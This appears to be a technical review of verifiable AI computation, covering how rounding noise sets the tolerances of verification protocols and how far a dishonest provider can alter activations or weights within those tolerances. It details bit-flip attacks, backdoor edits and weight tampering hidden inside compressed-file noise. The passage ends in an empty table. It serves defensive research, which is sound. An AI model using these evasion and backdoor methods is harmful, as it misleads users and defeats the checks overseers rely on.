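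Most margins are far larger than this noise, and model medians range from 4 to 19. But about 1% of positions lie within 0.1 of a tie, and about 0.01% within 0.001. For small distances, the share of positions within a given distance of a tie is roughly proportional to that distance, at 0.06 to 0.17 per unit of margin. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore reduces the number of flipped tokens about tenfold, but never to zero. Between 31% and 100% of answers differed across GPUs in bfloat16, compared with at most 0.51% in float32.

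The same proportions show how often a dishonest prover could flip a token without exceeding the noise. Suppose a verifier limits the change in the margin to the median for honest comparisons, which is too strict in practice because half of them would exceed it. A dishonest prover could still flip the token at about 4 to 11 positions in every 1,000 in bfloat16, and at about 2 to 6 in every million in float32, using the larger of the two medians.

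Services often report probabilities instead of logits, and these need a different tolerance. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on three types of Nvidia GPU and a Huawei Ascend chip, changing only the other requests in the batch. The noise was similar for all the models and chips. It was substantial for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Most of this pattern arises because a small change d in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.063, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.016 but one of 0.99 by only 0.0006. A verifier who allowed a change of 0.016 everywhere would let a token's probability rise from 0.001 to 0.017, which is a logit change of about 2.9, or 45 times the typical noise. The limit should therefore depend on the probability, or the verifier should compare logits.

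### Which differences cause the most noise

Cankaya compared runs that differed in one respect at a time and roughly ranked the sources of numerical differences. The number format and the method of compressing the weights had the largest effect, followed by the routine that computes attention and then the type of GPU. Batch size, the number of GPUs sharing each layer, and whether the model processes a text all at once or token by token mattered least. Differences from separate sources were roughly additive.

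In one set of tests, Cankaya ran a model on one type of GPU and repeated the run on another with one setting changed. The table divides the resulting difference in log-probabilities by the difference from changing the GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means that hardware noise hides the effect of the changed setting.

| Setting changed | Ratio, text processed all at once | Ratio, token by token |
|---|---|---|
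| Compression method (two 4-bit methods) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention routine | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

The largest source of noise, the choice of compression method, is also the easiest to remove. Two compression methods produce different weights, so the difference between them is not really rounding noise, and a hash of the compressed file shows which one the prover committed to. The prover can also declare its attention routine. If the verifier uses the same routine and weights, most of the remaining noise comes from the type of GPU.

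In Cankaya's tests, two versions of the A100 GPU gave identical activations, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. But results from the A40 and A100 differed about as much as those from the A100 and H100, even though the A40 and A100 belong to the same generation, Nvidia's Ampere.

Software updates can add noise even on the same chip. Cankaya moved a model on an A100 from version 11.8 to version 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, and the hidden states (the activations passed between layers) changed by 1–5% in relative L2 error. Cankaya attributes this to changes in the matrix routines the library selects. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 left every bit of the sampled activations unchanged. A verifier can't predict how much noise an update will add from how much the version number changes, so it has to test each update.

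A new chip or library can push honest runs past any tolerance based on measurements, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge for TAO's thresholds. They suggest approving a list of configurations for each model and recalibrating when a new configuration appears. Until the thresholds are recalibrated, honest providers that upgrade early risk disputes. If a verifier widens the tolerance to spare them, dishonest providers get the same extra room to tamper.

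### Setting the threshold below the noise

False alarms can rise steeply as a threshold drops into the range of honest noise. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured this for a test that looks for hardware faults in matrix multiplication. The test calculates the sum of each row of the product in two ways, which would agree in exact arithmetic, and raises an alarm if the two sums for any row differ by more than the threshold. Khosla ran it on 20,000 honest products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each with 4,096 rows to check, in bfloat16 on one Nvidia T4 GPU.

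| Threshold | Honest rows over the threshold | Honest products that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 1%, or about 40 per product | Practically all |
| 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1%, or about 4 per product | About 98% |
| 3.14 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1 in 4 billion | About 1 in a million |

Lowering the threshold by a little more than half turns a test that honest hardware almost always passes into one that it always fails. The last row is extrapolated from a curve fitted to the largest errors and may be too optimistic. In a pilot sample of 2,000 honest products, the largest error was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the threshold. If the true rate of errors over the threshold were one in a million, a sample of that size would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing one.

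Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up over a whole model. A language model with 36 layers and seven large matrix products per layer computes 252 products each time it processes a text. At one false alarm per million products, about one honest run in 4,000 would raise an alarm.

A threshold within the noise can still be useful if the verifier counts how many rows exceed it and compares that count with the honest average. At the lowest threshold in the table, honest products averaged 40.4 flagged rows, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so a product with 80 would be very suspicious, while one with 40 would be normal. TAO's percentile profiles use a similar principle. Counting helps detect tampering that affects many rows but is of little use against a change to only one or two.

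False alarms also cost honest providers money in a system with penalties. TAO requires providers to post a deposit, which they lose if a dispute goes against them. If 1% of honest answers led to a lost dispute and the penalty were 50 times the fee, an honest provider would lose half its income on average. The verifier would have to raise the fee, reduce the penalty or loosen the threshold, and the last two would make cheating more attractive.

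### Ways to reduce the noise and what they cost

The most effective general remedy is to compute in float32. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 one layer at a time. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged between configurations.

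Anyone who chooses float32 must also check that the GPU uses it. Cooper and colleagues warn that recent Nvidia chips often carry out multiplications requested in float32 in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs about 8,000 times more coarsely. Yao and colleagues switched TF32 off for TAO's measurements. If a prover left it on by mistake, its honest results could far exceed TAO's thresholds.

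The verifier can also recompute shorter segments, so that errors have less room to build up. The provider then has to record and hash activations at more points. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, Jin and colleagues measured these costs for inference:

| Layers per block | Added running time | Storage per request | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| 2 | 9% | 2.09 MB | 8.3 s |
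| 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |

Recording takes more time and storage in training. Blocks of two layers and four training steps added 36% to the running time and took up 201 GB for every 2,048 training examples. With four layers and 16 steps, the figures were 18% and 131 GB. Shorter blocks also reduce the noise much less than switching from bfloat16 to float32 does, so they can supplement higher precision but not replace it.

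A third approach is to keep the hardware and software the same. The simplest settings barely slow the model. TAO's settings, which stop the software from choosing routines unpredictably, made Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower, but they don't remove differences between GPU types. If the type of GPU is also kept the same, most of the noise disappears, even in bfloat16. When Cooper and colleagues changed only the mix of requests in the batch, the margins were identical in every bit at 95–99% of positions.

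Removing the rest of the noise requires controlling the effects of batching. One method uses routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Estimates of how much this slows the model vary widely. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one set of routines and a claim by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its own routines have minimal overhead. In the tests reported in *BlockLock* (2026), such routines more than doubled the response time of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Keeping the ordinary routines but always giving them batches of the same shape added only 5.4–6.9% to the response time. *CoRun* (2026) also controls the shape of the batches, and achieved 15–324% more throughput than the fixed-order routines.

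Fixing only part of the computation leaves some noise. Cooper and colleagues wrote float32 routines that add numbers in the same order on every GPU, but only for the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. With these routines, the margins on the A100 and the L40S matched in every bit at 98.4% of positions. The H100 used different routines for attention and some other steps, and its margins typically differed from those of the other two GPUs by about 0.000008. Cooper and colleagues' routines ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, so in this case less noise did not mean slower answers.

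Fixing the GPU type reduces speed only slightly but limits which chips a provider can use. The verifier needs access to the same type, or software that imitates its rounding. It also has to keep old chips and library versions available for as long as it may want to check old answers.

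## Experiments that alter activations within the tolerance

Honest float32 runs of a model differ very little, so a verifier can set tight limits on how much the activations may vary. Two teams have tested whether a dishonest provider that uses the weights it committed to can change an answer within such limits. Yao and colleagues fixed the limits and searched within them for changes that flip the model's prediction. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes that flip it and compared them with the numerical noise in honest runs.

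### TAO: flipping one prediction

The attacker in TAO's study is the provider, which is bound by its committed weights but knows the thresholds and the rules for narrowing down a dispute. It can't influence who sits on the committee. While the model runs, the provider adds a small amount to the output of each operation. An optimizer chooses these additions to close the gap between the scores of the model's top choice and the attacker's preferred target, while keeping each addition within its limit.

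Yao and colleagues attacked next-token prediction in Qwen3-8B, topic classification in BERT-large and image classification in ResNet-152. For each input, they ranked the alternative outputs by how far they scored below the top choice, divided the ranking into fifths and picked one target at random from each fifth. They tested the theoretical rounding bounds on 500 inputs (2,500 targets) and the measured thresholds on 250 inputs (1,250 targets). The table shows how often the attack succeeded for targets in the fifth closest to the top choice.

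| Limit on each addition | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rounding bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic rounding bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Half the probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Measured thresholds, at one, two or three times their size | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Distant targets were harder to reach on BERT-large, where the attack's success rate under the worst-case bound fell to 14.6% for the farthest fifth of targets. Distance mattered less on Qwen3-8B, where the attack still succeeded for 8.2% of the farthest targets.

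The worst-case figures probably understate the danger. When attacks on Qwen3-8B's nearest targets failed under that bound, they had still closed 98% of the gap on average, compared with 94% on BERT-large. The search also stopped once the gap had stayed below a thousandth of its original size and was hardly changing, so some recorded failures may have been just short of a flip. A slightly better optimizer might succeed much more often. A verifier who relied on worst-case bounds alone would therefore have little protection on these two models.

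Attacks that failed under the measured thresholds were much further from succeeding. With the original thresholds, the attack closed about 4% of the gap to the nearest targets on Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152, and 0.3% on BERT-large. With the thresholds tripled, it closed 11%, 12% and 0.8%, respectively. The tripled thresholds are the ones that matter in practice, because TAO triples its measurements before committing to them.

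### How the attacker's reach shrinks with the tolerance

The failed attacks also show how much a tighter tolerance limits the attacker. The next table shows by how many logits, on average, these attacks narrowed the gap to the nearest targets.

| Model | Measured thresholds | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

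The attacker's reach is almost proportional to the tolerance. On Qwen3-8B, doubling the thresholds multiplied the reach by 1.9, and tripling them multiplied it by 2.7. This is what one would expect if the additions are small enough for the model to respond to them almost linearly. The change in the gap is then roughly the sum of the effects of the separate additions, and each effect grows in step with its addition. If K is the reach per unit of tolerance,

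reach ≈ K × tolerance,

and a target is safe from this attack when it trails the top choice by more than K times the tolerance. The Lipschitz bound on logits has the same form, but its constant covers the worst conceivable case. K describes what one particular attack achieved, so a better attack could have a larger K.

When the limits are loose, tightening them does not reduce the reach proportionally. Halving the probabilistic bound halved the reach on ResNet-152, from 0.50 to 0.25, and more than halved it on BERT-large. On Qwen3-8B it lowered the reach only from 7.3 to 5.9 logits, but successful attacks on that model still fell from 38 to 12 out of 2,500. Tightening a loose limit can therefore prevent many attacks even if the typical failed attack gets almost as far as before.

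Measured thresholds can be looser than theoretical bounds. On ResNet-152, the tripled measured thresholds gave the attacker a reach of 0.94, nearly twice the 0.50 it had under the probabilistic bound. The measurements compare complete runs on different GPUs, so they probably include errors carried over from earlier operations, whereas the theoretical bound covers only the rounding in a single operation. A verifier can avoid this weakness by rejecting any result that exceeds either limit.

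The verifier can't keep shrinking the thresholds. Without their threefold safety margin, they equal the largest differences that Yao and colleagues saw between honest runs. Removing that margin would cut the attacker's reach on Qwen3-8B from about 2 logits to 0.8, but an unfamiliar input or chip could then push an honest provider over the limit. To lower the thresholds further, the verifier would first have to reduce the noise between honest runs.

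### Near-ties and longer texts

No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds. With 250 attacks on each fifth of the targets, the true success rate for that fifth could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. Combining the fifths gives 1,250 attacks, but those on the same input aren't independent. The 1.2% limit applies only to this optimizer and to targets chosen in this way.

The choice of targets matters most for the language model. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the nearest fifth contains about 30,000 candidates. The targets drawn from it trailed the top token by about 18 logits on average, a gap that makes a token tens of millions of times less likely. There was a less than 1% chance that any of the 250 attacks targeted the second-ranked token. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a provider could force an almost arbitrary word into the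 text, rather than choose between two plausible ones.

Choosing between plausible words looks much easier. Cooper and colleagues found that, close to a tie, each logit of margin between the top two tokens accounts for 6–17% of positions, depending on the model. If that rate holds up to two logits, the top two tokens are within 0.77 logits of each other at about 5–13% of positions, and within 2.05 at about 12–35%. A provider with the reach measured on Qwen3-8B might be able to swap the top two tokens at those positions. These percentages may overstate how often a swap is possible, because the top two tokens often have similar meanings, and a change that raises the score of one then tends to raise the other too. But even a tenth of the 5% estimate would be about five positions in a text of 1,000 tokens.

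In a long answer, the provider can try to flip the token at every position, and each successful flip changes the text that the model continues from. Yao and colleagues write that in a TAO dispute over a whole text, the two sides would first find the earliest step on which they disagree and then search within that step. But the attack study covered only one next token per input, so it doesn't show how far a provider could steer an answer with a series of small choices.

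As a safeguard, Yao and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree beforehand on how to choose between tokens with almost equal scores, for instance by alphabetical order or by a hash of public data. Honest runs would then produce the same token despite rounding, and the provider couldn't choose whichever near-tied token it preferred. But the rule needs a cut-off for "almost equal", and a provider could push a token's score across that cut-off just as it could push it above another token's score. The provider would have less control over the result, because the tied tokens would still be chosen between by the agreed rule.

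### Local limits and the final logits

The attacker's reach of 0.77 logits is far larger than the rounding differences in the final scores between honest runs. Cooper and colleagues found that the margin typically changed by no more than 0.000036 between GPUs in float32, which is less than a twenty-thousandth of that reach. The two results come from different models and chips, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The gap is probably this large because the attacker's additions, unlike rounding errors, all push the same way. The attacker can make these additions at thousands of operations in Qwen3-8B's graph.

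A challenger who recomputed the whole answer would easily notice a shift of that size in the logits. But TAO settles a dispute by narrowing it to one operation, whose inputs both sides accept. The committee would then find the provider's addition to that operation within the threshold, and the provider would win. The attack study follows this rule by counting a flip as a success whenever every addition stays within its own limit.

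A separate tolerance on the final logits would close much of this gap. If the verifier allowed each logit to differ by at most t from a complete recomputation, the provider could overturn a margin of at most 2t, however many operations it altered. In float32, t could be thousands of times smaller than 0.77. But the committee would then have to run the whole model to settle a dispute, and TAO narrows disputes to one operation to avoid that.

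### AFTUNE: the smallest change that works

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the provider adds a perturbation to the activations at every boundary between blocks. An optimizer searches for the smallest perturbations, measured by their combined L2 norm, that make the model change its answer. The attack succeeds with any wrong answer in one version and only with a specific wrong answer in the other. The team tested language models and image classifiers with blocks of different lengths.

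In bfloat16, the successful perturbations were often too close to honest error for any threshold to separate the two. In float32, even the smallest perturbation in any configuration was orders of magnitude larger than the honest error. Float64 widened the gap further, but Jin and colleagues consider the extra precision unnecessary.

The comparison with the smallest perturbation makes the float32 result more convincing. The optimizer minimized the total size of the changes, whereas a real attacker would want to keep the change at every boundary below the threshold, and might therefore spread the changes more evenly. But if the model responds roughly linearly, an attack whose every change was smaller than the smallest one found would move the scores less than the original attack did, and would fail. An even spread could lower the largest change without bringing all of them down to the level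 of float32 noise.

The largest perturbations were mostly in early layers and the smallest in later ones. Jin and colleagues explain that changes in later layers have a shorter path to the output and so don't need to be as large. But the optimizer chose all the changes together, and the most efficient combination puts the largest changes where each unit of change has the most effect. The large changes in early layers could therefore mean that those layers are especially sensitive, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a looser threshold is safe there.

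Longer blocks raised the smallest perturbation the attacker needed, since there were fewer boundaries to use. They also increase honest noise, so the verifier gains only if the perturbation grows faster than the noise. The number of places open to attack may also explain why AFTUNE's margin of safety looks wider than TAO's. Blocks of four layers divide Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers into eight pieces, while TAO's attacker can alter every operation. If the reach of TAO's attacker kept growing in proportion to the thresholds, thresholds about nine times as loose as the tripled ones would be enough to flip a typical target in Qwen3-8B's nearest fifth. That is a gap of about one order of magnitude, while AFTUNE found a gap of several orders.

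Both studies indicate that the number format matters. Yao and colleagues ran their attacks only in float32. Honest noise is three to four orders of magnitude larger in bfloat16, so thresholds based on it would have to grow by a similar factor. That would make them at least as loose as the worst-case float32 bounds, which are 100 to 1,000 times the measured thresholds on transformers. Attacks often succeeded under those bounds, so TAO's result of zero successes would be unlikely to hold in bfloat16.

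Even in float32, the separation can't hold for every input, because the change needed to flip an answer shrinks towards zero as the top two scores approach a tie. About one position in 10,000 has a margin below 0.001. AFTUNE's results cover only the inputs the team tested, and a provider who can wait for a near-tie has an easier task.

Both teams also attacked ordinary models, whose developers hadn't tried to make them sensitive to rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) modified a small classifier of handwritten digits so that its accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. A second version did the reverse, and three others responded to the order of the calculations. Differences the size of rounding errors determine the answers of such models. TAO's attacker can't alter the committed weights, but a dishonest model owner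 could commit to weights like these from the start. The low success rates on Qwen3-8B and BERT-large wouldn't apply to that model.

### Whether the provider has enough time

A provider that answers requests live has little time to compute a perturbation, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a normal inference took about 0.34 seconds on both language models. An optimizer has to run the model forwards and then backwards at every step, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass. At roughly one second per step, 100 steps would take more than a minute and a half. A user waiting for a chatbot would notice the delay, especially if it recurred for every altered token.

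The argument is weaker in other settings. Nobody times the answers when a provider processes documents overnight, and an inspector who checks records months later may not know how long an answer took. A provider can also prepare in advance if it expects a particular prompt, such as a standard test question. Flipping a near-tie may take only a few steps, and extra hardware can shorten each one. The delay protects users best when the input is unpredictable, the deadline is short and the provider wants to force an unlikely answer.

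The time a provider has to search for a perturbation also depends on when it must commit to its activations. If the hashes of the activations are due with the answer, the provider must finish searching by then. TAO's first commitment covers the input and the output but not the intermediate results, which the provider commits to only if someone opens a dispute. The deadlines in the dispute therefore limit the search in TAO, rather than the response time of the service. Requiring a hash of the activations with every answer would limit the search to the response time, but it would take more hashing and storage.

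Yao and colleagues make a related argument about the provider's financial incentives. Their economic model distinguishes cheap cheating, such as running a smaller AI model, from targeted cheating, such as the attack on activations. A provider that cheats cheaply risks losing its deposit, but targeted cheating carries no penalty in this model because the changes stay within the thresholds. The profit from targeted cheating is therefore the fee minus the cost of the attack. Yao and colleagues conclude that the attack is unprofitable because it costs far more than the fee.

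That conclusion holds for a provider who only wants the fee, but it doesn't cover one who also gains from the altered answer, for example because the answer approves a loan or recommends a product. For such a provider, the attack is worthwhile whenever the fee plus the gain from the altered answer exceeds the cost of the attack. The number of successful attacks in the study isn't enough to determine how often that happens. Determining it would require estimates of the computing cost per successful flip, including flips of near-ties, and of what particular flips are worth.

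### Protocols that have not tested their own tolerance

Some newer protocols accept small errors without measuring what an attacker could do with them. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, in which an untrusted GPU computes attention and a trusted execution environment checks the results. To check a matrix product without recomputing it, the trusted environment multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a secret random vector. In exact arithmetic, the two results would agree if the product were correct. VeriAttn accepts them if they differ by at most a tolerance ε.

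The chance of missing an error depends on its size relative to ε. If the error is confined to one row of the product and has L2 norm σ, a single check accepts it with probability

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chen and colleagues repeat each check ten times with independent random vectors. Leaving rounding aside, an error with σ = 2ε then passes less than once in 10,000 attempts, and one with σ = ε passes about 2% of the time. With σ = ε/3 it passes about 97% of the time. The check is therefore very reliable against errors well above the tolerance and almost useless against those well below it.

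Chen and colleagues treat differences within the tolerance as normal numerical variation, citing research on compressed models which shows that language models often tolerate small losses of precision. But compression errors aren't aimed at a particular answer. TAO's results suggest that changes no larger than normal variation can move the scores much further when an attacker coordinates them.

VeriAttn's own tests don't address this possibility. In one test, Chen and colleagues introduced random errors that the checks could detect, altering entries by 1% of their value, or by 0.01 for values below 1. The system caught all 1,000 corrupted runs for each of its four checks and raised no false alarms in the same number of clean runs. The other test involved no attacker and compared honest VeriAttn runs with ordinary inference on four models. The largest difference in any logit was 0.0031, and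 the top token always matched.

The size of the tolerance makes the omission more important. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest difference they saw in honest float16 runs. Float16 rounds 8,192 times more coarsely than float32, so this tolerance may let an attacker alter activations much more than TAO's float32 thresholds do. It is unknown how much harm an attacker could do within it.

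Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) leave the same question open in *TensorCommitments*. Their verifier samples parts of a committed computation and recomputes them, accepting differences within a tolerance. They prove that it accepts an incorrect computation with probability at most 1 − δ, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, where δ is the probability that the verifier samples an error above the tolerance. If every error stays below the tolerance, δ is zero and the bound is 100%, so the proof offers no protection against such errors.

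In tests on the language model LLaMA2-13B, the system detected 96% of attacks, which included random noise and altered prompts. Baser and colleagues didn't optimize the attacks to stay within the tolerance, so the detection rate can't show how well the tolerance was chosen. Running an attack like TAO's against the tolerances of both protocols would show how many logits an attacker can gain within each and how quickly that number falls as the tolerance shrinks.

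## Experiments that alter the weights

Tampering with the weights has to succeed only once, unlike tampering with the activations. The verifier checks stored files by hash, so a dishonest prover can exploit a tolerance on weights only in the steps that the verifier recomputes, mainly training updates and compression. Whether tampering in those steps fits within the tolerance depends on how small a harmful change can be.

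### Changes to a handful of weights

The best evidence for doubting that small tolerances protect against tampering comes from research on memory faults, in which an attacker flips single bits of a model that is already loaded. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven open language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In bfloat16, flipping one bit in one weight reduced every model's accuracy from 53–77% to zero on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. The altered models no longer gave usable answers. On each test, every model had between 7 and 62 known bits that could each push its accuracy below chance.

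In *TFL*, the same team (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) made the effect selective. They flipped 3 to 14 bits in three models, and each model gave chosen false answers to two factual questions, one of them about the first US president. With three flipped bits, Qwen3-8B still solved 85% of a set of school mathematics problems. Plausible falsehoods took fewer flips than absurd ones. In a separate comparison on that model, four flips were enough for two plausible wrong answers, while two invented ones took 32 and left the mathematics score at 60% instead of 81%.

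Which weights are changed can matter more than how many. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the 0.1% of Llama3-8B's weights that they judged most important for safety. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 15.3% to 42.4%. Noise on a random 0.1% of the weights left the share at 15.3%, and noise on a random 5% raised it only to 16.5%. Though a small fraction of the model, 0.1% is still about eight million weights.

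Flipping a carefully chosen bit does not always damage a model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took 64 bits from each of five selection methods and flipped them one at a time in weights stored as 8-bit integers. Of the 320 flips per model, 123 reduced accuracy by at least a tenth in Mistral-7B, 85 in Llama-2-7B and only 5 in Gemma-2-2B. The selection methods were designed to find bits that do harm together, so a search for the single worst bit might find more damaging ones. Even so, the Gemma-2-2B result is a reason not to assume that one flipped bit can make any model collapse in any format.

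These studies also define a small change differently from how a verifier needs to. In both bit-flip attacks, each altered weight stays between the smallest and largest weights of its layer, so it looks normal to someone who has only the altered model. A change from 0.5 to −0.5 can meet that condition, but it is a 200% difference to a verifier that has recomputed the original weight. Whether the verifier notices depends on whether it compares weights one by one or adds up the differences first.

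### Poisoning a recomputed training update

AFTUNE compares weights, like activations, by relative L2 error, which combines the differences in individual weights into one measure. Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide a harmful change within the error that arises when honest training steps are recomputed. They tried two attacks on language models and image classifiers. One planted a backdoor, and the other made the model get a particular example wrong. In both, an optimizer adjusted all the weights at once and searched for the successful change with the smallest L2 norm.

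The weight changes that succeeded were orders of magnitude larger than the numerical error in honest runs, even in bfloat16. Each attack had to work on only one sample, which is easier than planting a backdoor that works on many inputs.

The result is surprising because bfloat16 left no reliable gap in the same team's attacks on activations. A likely reason is that the verifier starts each training check from a hashed copy of the weights, so rounding can affect only the update. At the language models' learning rate of 10⁻⁵, an update changes the weights very little. When checking activations, however, the verifier has to recompute them entirely.

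Jin and colleagues also applied two published model-editing attacks to four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. BadEdit installs a backdoor that responds to a trigger, and Concept-ROT installs one that responds to a topic, in this case computer science. When the verifier recomputed the altered parts, both attacks produced large deviations from the clean values. The verifier has to pick an altered part to detect these deviations. The edits fell in two blocks, so a random check of 10% of all blocks would include at least one edited block about 19% of the time.

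Jin and colleagues did not try edits confined to a few weights, or edits optimized to stay below a threshold. A search over all the weights covers sparse edits in principle, but an optimizer that improves a change gradually may never find the few weights that matter most. Suppose one weight in a model of eight billion moves by ten standard deviations. The relative L2 change is 10/√(8 × 10⁹), or about 0.0001, across the whole model and about 0.0007 within that weight's own layer. Rounding every weight to bfloat16 changes the model by about 0.0015, so a single destructive edit could be smaller than ordinary rounding by this measure.

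Small changes could also build up over a training run, because each block of training steps has its own tolerance. If a prover shifted the weights by the full tolerance τ in the same direction in each of n blocks, the total shift could reach nτ. AFTUNE's standard test has 16 blocks of eight steps (2,048 samples in batches of 16), and a factor of 16 does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A run of 100,000 steps would have 12,500 blocks, which might be enough to close it, although the honest part of the training could undo some of the drift. The experiments therefore support a tolerance for short fine-tuning runs much better than for long ones.

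### How much tampering fits in a compressed file

Compression is the other step in which honest recomputation can change the weights, and Liu and Tsai measured how many edits an attacker could hide within those honest differences. They used GGUF, a file format for running compressed language models on ordinary computers, and worked mainly with the 4-bit version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In such a file, small blocks of weights share a scale, and each weight is a 4-bit code that selects one of 16 levels.

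Changing a weight's code by one step moves the weight by a median of about 0.27 standard deviations (σ) of the weights in its matrix. Without tampering, two builds of the compression software on the same type of processor, one with a different compiler setting, disagreed on 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014σ. A typical edit is thus about 20 times as large as a typical difference between the builds, however few edits are made.

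Liu and Tsai therefore counted the share of weights that had moved by more than 0.1σ. The share was 0.018% between those two builds and 0.13–0.19% between the reference and a build for a different processor. A verifier who doesn't know where a file was built has to allow for the noisiest pair they might encounter. Liu and Tsai calibrated the threshold on five pairs of environments and got 0.19%. This threshold raised no alarm on a published file that wasn't used in the calibration, and it caught every file in which at least 0.2% of the weights had one-step edits at random places.

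About two million random edits, just under 0.2% of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, can go undetected. If the verifier knows which pair of environments it is comparing, that number falls to about 200,000, so here a tolerance ten times tighter allows a tenth as many random edits. Both numbers are far larger than the 14 bits that were enough to change two answers. Each additional environment that the verifier accepts can raise the threshold but never lower it.

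An attacker has no reason to choose weights at random, and two other experiments show how much the choice matters. About 0.43% of the weights sit in blocks with such small scales that one step moves them by less than 0.1σ. Edits to all 4.7 million of these weights passed every statistical test, but their total change was four to eight times smaller than the same number of random edits would make. Liu and Tsai therefore consider this blind spot limited.

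The other test was a targeted edit to the embedding of a single token, in a part of the file that uses 6-bit codes with finer steps. No number changed by more than 0.1σ. The edit changed the model's next word on two of three prompts. For example, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit could overcome a logit margin of about four, but the answer to the third prompt, "two plus two equals", stayed the same. The test shows that a harmful edit can pass the statistical checks, but three prompts are too few to show how often one would, or whether the model would still behave normally elsewhere.

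### What each measure misses

Suppose a fraction p of a model's weights each move by c standard deviations. If the weights average about zero, then

relative L2 change = c√p.

The largest change is c, whatever p is. The next table applies the formula to several cases. Its last row uses the two GGUF builds that disagreed on 0.22% of the weights. At least half of those weights moved by 0.014σ or more, which sets a lower bound on the L2 change.

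| Change | Share of weights moved | Largest move | Relative L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of a billion weights, one 4-bit step each | 1 in a million | 0.27σ | 0.00027 |
| Random one-step edits at the detection limit | 1 in 500 | about 0.27σ | 0.012 |
| Every weight, by a thousandth of σ | All | 0.001σ | 0.001 |
| Honest difference between two GGUF builds | 1 in 450 | at most 2.36σ | at least 0.00046 |

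The 1,000 edits in the first row are a smaller change by L2 than the honest difference in the last row, so an L2 threshold wide enough for honest builds would let them through. A check on the largest move would also pass them, because their largest move is 0.27σ and the largest honest move in GGUF files was 2.36σ. That check does catch extreme edits, since moving a single weight's code to its farthest level shifted the weight by at least 2.40σ in every trial. Counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1σ doesn't help with the 1,000 edits either, because the share that moves that far between honest builds is already 180 times larger.

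Each measure therefore has its own gap:

- The L2 norm misses large changes to a few weights.
- The maximum misses any number of changes that are each smaller than the largest honest one. A single honest outlier loosens the limit for every weight.
- The count misses changes below its cut-off, and it also misses a few changes of any size.

The difference matters most when a model's behaviour depends heavily on a small number of weights. An L2 limit lets the prover concentrate the whole permitted change in the most sensitive weights. With a billion weights, a relative L2 limit of 0.001 allows one weight to move by 32σ. A maximum limit of 0.001σ holds every weight to that distance and also keeps the relative L2 change within 0.001. The maximum limit is therefore a much better defence against edits like the bit flips, provided honest noise is low enough to permit it. Jin and colleagues report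 honest error only in the L2 norm, so their experiments don't establish how tight a maximum limit AFTUNE could use.

A verifier can also apply the L2 norm to smaller groups of weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the embedding of one token has about 1,500 numbers. If all of them moved by one typical 6-bit step, 0.06σ, the relative L2 change would be about 0.00006 over the whole model but about 0.06 over that token's embedding. Liu and Tsai suggest that a statistic sensitive to clustered changes like these might detect smaller amounts of tampering than theirs can. It would need careful calibration, because differences that don't come from tampering also cluster. For example, when the software picks a different scale for a block, every weight in the block can move at once.

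A limit on the size of a weight change guarantees something about behaviour only when combined with a Lipschitz constant. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives such a bound for a model's rate of unsafe answers, but does not estimate the constant and warns that it can be large. The bound limits how far the weight change can improve the model's safety as well as how far it can reduce it.

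### Reconciling the results

The bit-flip attacks caused harm by changing a few bits, whereas harm in AFTUNE's experiments required a large change. These results are compatible because a change can be small in different ways. It can alter few weights, have a small norm, or leave ordinary answers unchanged, and none of these implies the others. The L2 figures for the bit flips in the table are estimates that assume each altered weight moved by 10σ.

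| Attack | Weights changed | Relative L2 change | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
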